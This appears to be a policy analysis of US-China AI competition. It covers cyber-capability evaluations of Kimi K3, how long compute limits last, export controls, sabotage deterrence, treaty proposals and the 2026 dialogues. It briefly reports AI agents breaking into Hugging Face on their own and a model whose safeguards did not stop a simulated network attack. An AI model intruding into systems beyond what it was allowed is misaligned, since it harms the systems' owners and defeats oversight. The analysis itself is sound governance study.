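Comparing Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American models on a single set of tests can be misleading. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key tests. But Amodei was not talking about those tests. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never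 gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the uneven result. A student model learns from its teacher's outputs, and safeguards on the public versions of the American models limit what they output about advanced hacking. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking skills.

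### How long a limit on compute lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability needs ten times the training compute that a limit allows. The limit keeps the ability out of reach until better methods have cut that requirement tenfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, this takes

ln 10 / ln k years.

Estimates of k vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which makes k roughly 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, supports a higher k of about 6. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so any such estimate depends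 on guesses, and Epoch AI labels its own figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) gives rates between 16× and 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. The last column of the table starts from the earlier example of a three-month training run on 30,000 H100 chips.

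| Yearly fall in compute needed (k) | Source | Time for a tenfold fall | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.1 years | About 3,300 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | About 830 |
| 16 | Scher, low estimate | 0.8 years | About 120 |
| 60 | Scher, high estimate | 0.6 years | About 8 |

The high rates measure how little compute developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, so they include the benefit of copying. For example, DeepSeek released R1 only months after OpenAI's o1 appeared, and it knew before it started that the approach worked. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

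If every developer respects a limit, there is no capability beyond it to copy. The lower rates are then probably the better guide, and a tenfold margin might last one to two years. Once one developer crosses the limit, the higher rates could apply to everyone else, and the same margin might last only seven to ten months.

### What happens to followers when the leaders slow

A few companies can only briefly delay a capability's arrival by declining to build it. But followers that depend on the leaders also slow down when the leaders do.

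Suppose the followers are six months behind and advance as fast as the leaders did while they have something to copy, but only half as fast on their own. If all the leaders stop for a year, the followers catch up after six months, then make three months' worth of progress in the other six. The frontier moves by three months instead of twelve, so the pause delays it by nine months even though no follower agreed to pause. If the followers were just as fast on their own, the delay would be six months, the length of the original gap. The leaders lose their lead in both cases, ending the year three months behind in the first and six months behind in the second.

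How fast the followers would progress on their own is hard to judge because nobody has seen them work without a leader to follow. DeepSeek has invented efficient methods of its own, so it would still make some progress. Epoch AI thinks companies with the most compute have produced most of the notable innovations, including the first reasoning models, which suggests that followers would slow considerably. But a pause long enough for China to obtain many more chips would make the followers less dependent on the leader.

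A leading company that keeps building models but doesn't release them avoids losing its place in the race. It also denies followers the outputs they could use to distil those models. But accidents inside the company remain possible, and the model weights would be more valuable to anyone who stole them.

### Keeping it back or getting ready

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that as AI gets cheaper, trying to keep an ability from everyone would require governments to watch ever smaller computers. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three each year (k = 3), a training run that takes 30,000 chips today would take 30 in about six years, few enough for a university department to own. At k = 60, this would happen in under two years. Toner would rather use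 the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen society's defences.

AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if AI lets small groups cause massive destruction, any system of control will have to put non-proliferation first, because a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They think non-proliferation may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, though they concede that AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Defenders can also be slow to adapt. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a hospital cannot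 change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He opposes publishing the weights of dangerous models.

Those who favour adaptation can answer that withholding models also keeps them from defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Supporters of non-proliferation can reply that the buffer exists only because companies protect and withhold their models. The two policies therefore conflict less than their advocates suggest, since withholding models gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it to prepare.

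How much time defenders need depends on whether people can copy the defence as easily as the attack. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, so a few months can help a great deal, but only if users receive it quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by delivering repairs sooner after publishing them. But vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people individually, and better ventilation has to be installed building by building. A delay of four to seven months is far too short for that, so the case for withholding is stronger for biological abilities, even if the secret eventually gets out.

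Followers can also lengthen the buffer. Zhipu, which had published GLM-5.2 freely, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of its hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, so the delay lasted at most two and a half months.

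## Persuading, denying and deterring rival states

A government can order its own companies to slow down, but not another country's. To restrain a rival state, it can offer the rival something in return for holding back, promise not to abuse its own lead, keep the rival from getting the chips it needs, or threaten to wreck its project. In late 2026 the United States relied mainly on withholding chips, though it had also begun to talk to China about the dangers of AI.

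### Technology in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees this exchange. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models whether a similar bargain could prevent a race for AI.

Two states in the model do research over successive periods, and what they learn accumulates. Discoveries arrive at random. Each benefits the state that makes it, but some turn out to harm both states once someone deploys them. The first state to build transformative AI gets a large reward, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of research.

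Sharing discoveries can keep a lagging state out of a race when payments would fail. In an invented example, a laggard two years behind has a one in four chance of winning a prize worth 100 if it spends 10 on racing, so it expects to gain 15. The leader offers it 5 a year to stay out. After two years without research, the laggard is four years behind and its chance of winning has dropped to one in twenty. It would now expect to lose 5 by racing, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee that it will collect only 10, less than it expects to gain by racing, so it races. A large payment at the outset fails too, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume racing, so the leader has to keep sharing.

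Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a deal depends on the gap between them. If everyday AI advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind to stay out. If those advances are worth more and the reward for winning is also high, a deal requires a gap that is neither too large nor too small. The leader will share only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, but a laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up. The model does not measure the gap in months, so it cannot show whether China's lag of six to twelve months falls in that range.

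Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. They point out that a leader usually can't sell products based on a discovery without revealing it, which makes hiding expensive. This is less reassuring for AI, because a company can profit from a hidden model by using it for research.

The nuclear record is fairly encouraging. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons, although they acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers also kept the number down. Offering assistance in exchange for restraint has sometimes failed badly. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors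 if it froze its weapons programme. The reactors were never finished, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Deciding what to share is also harder with AI. A state can share a power reactor without sharing a bomb, but a model that designs drugs may also be able to design pathogens. The leader could share results such as medicines, software repairs and safety methods instead of the models themselves, or it could sell supervised access to the models. But the laggard could use that access to distil the model, so the leader might give away more than it meant to.

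### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a far more ambitious exchange in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to hand the whole technology to an international authority. The authority would own or control uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and it would license and inspect other nuclear work. States that cheated would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

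The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Each side's plan required the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to give up those bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949.

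Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, concluded from this episode that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's existence, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably made matters worse. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, which can't have helped persuade Moscow that the offer was sincere.

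Stafford and Trager's model suggests another reason for the failure. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. An American official who believed him had little reason to offer better terms. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 and was receiving secrets from spies, so he knew the Soviets were much closer. But he may have been determined to have the bomb whatever the Americans offered.

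AI negotiators could reduce the problem of who goes first by dividing the exchange into small steps that both sides take together. If one side cheated, the other would lose at most one step's worth. Baruch's plan also had stages, but the Americans would have given up their bombs only in the last ones.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A state that expects to win a race might calm its rival by promising not to abuse the victory. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could make such a promise believable. They worry that China or Russia might start a preventive war, despite the risk of nuclear escalation, if they came to think that American AI was about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage and that the United States would use it to destroy their independence. Patell and Guest call such abuse "trampling".

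The promise would restrain the use of powerful AI, not its development. It would be in America's interest if avoiding a war with a rival is worth more than being able to overpower it. Patell and Guest mention a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning.

Governments usually make promises believable by accepting or risking a loss. A state can tie its hands, so that it loses something only if it breaks its word. It can accept a loss at the outset, or in instalments over the following years. It can also accept a loss that it partly recovers by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest argue that two problems weaken all of these methods when one state is certain to get overwhelming power.

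They call the first the power shift problem. Suppose the United States would lose reputation worth 10 by breaking a promise. That loss would deter a breach worth 3 today, but not one that powerful AI has made worth 100. A government with bad intentions could therefore make large sacrifices to look peaceful and wait. Reputation may also matter less by then. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a breach only if they still have some power over the United States afterwards.

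The type shift problem is that intentions change. A rival might believe that the present American government is sincere and still fear its successor, or fear what the same officials would want once AI gave them far more power. No official has ever held that much power, so past behaviour is a poor guide.

Patell and Guest's practical options include diplomacy and changes to the AI systems. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave, or use hardware that prevents systems from having certain capabilities. The government could change who works with the systems, how officials use them internally and who can authorise war. Most of these are rules that a later government could rewrite. They would probably do more to stop a few officials from acting rashly than to stop a government that had changed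 its mind.

The more speculative options include "active shields", systems that degrade automatically, and escrow, in which a third party holds something until agreed conditions are met. These could come closer to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, after which trampling would be very difficult or impossible. But they depend partly on technology that nobody has developed yet.

Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure what will happen, which is the realistic case. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage from AI and abuse it. The rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined chance is 12 per cent.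 If American reassurance lowers only the last figure, from 60 to 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to 8 per cent and the rival no longer attacks, though it still has plenty of reason to distrust the United States. The American promise of restraint also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

American companies, not the government, are building the most powerful systems, but a government promise could still matter. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's success as part of American state power.

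### Keeping chips from a rival

Export controls are meant to slow a rival whether or not it wants to hold back. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the best American chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of them.

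Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, and on 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

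At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100 chips would take ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model in one place, but much less of one to using an existing model for a hacking campaign. A company might also rent from several data centres, as long as they aren't linked closely enough to count as one.

The rule may not survive unchanged. The department had previously said that its export regulations did not cover selling computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, suggests that the department had thought it needed this change in the law. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.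 Smuggling is another weakness. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

Supporters of export controls say the controls give the leader time to take more care. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the lead raised the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models.

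Opponents answer that controls make the rival more determined to race. China's foreign ministry accused the United States in December of building a "technological iron curtain". Greater determination to race could cancel the whole benefit of a longer lead. In the example, if the controls that doubled the lead also convinced both sides that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the leader's safety would fall back to 0.4.

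Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to A News. Trump made this point in November, when he said he wanted to sell China only older chips: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, controls will keep working for some time, but each year they give Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed market. Controls also make a later agreement harder to check, because inspectors would depend on China for Huawei's sales records.

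Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with unlimited chips, so neither side of this dispute has a clean test of its view. The claim that controls delay China is better supported than the claim that anyone will use the delay for safety. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to keep the lead rather than use it to slow down. Controls would contribute more directly to restraint if the United States offered to relax them in return for Chinese limits, because China would then gain something by agreeing. The rule shows no sign of such an offer.

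### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argues that states can deter each other from trying to dominate with AI. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others, they would disable its AI project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

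Hendrycks and colleagues think such a situation already exists to some extent, because a large AI project is easy to damage and the major powers have the means to do so. They want states to make the situation more stable by saying clearly how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important respect. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, but a state that wants to prevent AI dominance has to strike before anything has happened, relying on what its spies report about a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that states may overlook a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. An advance in algorithms would be especially easy to miss. A defender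 of the threat could reply that the last steps to superintelligence would probably still take an enormous data centre and hundreds of people, some of whom would talk. That may be true, but when METR's experts saw Anthropic's internal records, they were surprised by how fast the company was moving, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually see less.

A second difficulty is setting the threshold for sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubted that states could agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. AI improves gradually, so no single event, like a missile launch, marks the threshold. Suppose a state puts the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the expected harm from retaliation at 20, and sabotage would prevent dominance half the time. The state should strike once it thinks the rival's project is more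 than 40 per cent likely to lead to dominance. If the expected harm from retaliation is 40, the threshold is 80 per cent. The rival knows none of these numbers, so it can't tell how far it may safely go. Some vagueness can encourage caution, as it did in the Cold War, but it can also lead a state to cross the threshold unknowingly.

Sabotage may also achieve little, as Wildeford and Delaney argue in their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some support to this view. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within about a year. A damaged AI project could recover faster, because the developer can keep copies of its model's weights and move work to other data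 centres. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an air strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit the territory of a nuclear power.

Accidents could start the same process. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considered what would happen if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems on their own, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately. Giving that assurance would be especially hard for two states that had each promised to sabotage the other's projects.

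According to Patell and Guest, writers differ greatly on how likely preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If so, deterrence has the advantage of not requiring trust. But a threat that depends on uncertain intelligence about rivals and an unstated threshold is a dangerous substitute for an agreement. The threat may be more useful as a reason to negotiate one, since a state that fears sabotage would gain by letting inspectors confirm that its project is harmless.

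### A treaty against premature superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the advance of dangerous AI until it can continue safely. The main terms are:

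- No state allows a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP may go ahead under monitoring.
- Owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it to a facility that inspectors can monitor.
- States prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.
- People can go on using existing AI systems that are safe.

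Meta used 38 times as much compute as the cap allows to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because methods keep improving and because hidden clusters must stay harmless. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100 chips would need almost five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six months. The ban on research is supposed to prevent such improvements, but it would be hard to enforce.

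A freeze would raise some of the same objections as the Baruch Plan. American companies would keep their existing models, which are stronger than China's, and nobody could lawfully train replacements above the cap. China would have to accept second place while the treaty lasted. The United States would have to give up the lead that its export controls are supposed to protect. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if adopted now, but concede that the political will does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought in November 2026 that even "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

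### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

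China's foreign ministry said the dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says the White House described the outcome in similar terms but used "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The two governments had agreed to talk, but neither had accepted a limit on what it could build.

The incident channel could still be valuable, because it would let a government explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack. Its value depends on details the announcements left open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion, and who would be at each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November round to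 settle what counts as a serious risk, which events a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. The agreement resembles the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides can understand that earlier limit without further negotiation, but "major"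 and "involvement" are matters of degree, so each side could interpret the new one as it liked. Neither government gave up much, because both have their own reasons to keep control of their armed forces.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails restrict only how the two states use AI, but hard to reconcile if the guardrails would slow its development.

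China's official position is more compatible with an agreement, but no more specific. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking. These controls would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities but not their development in China, much as American companies have restricted access to their strongest cyber tools.

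The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.
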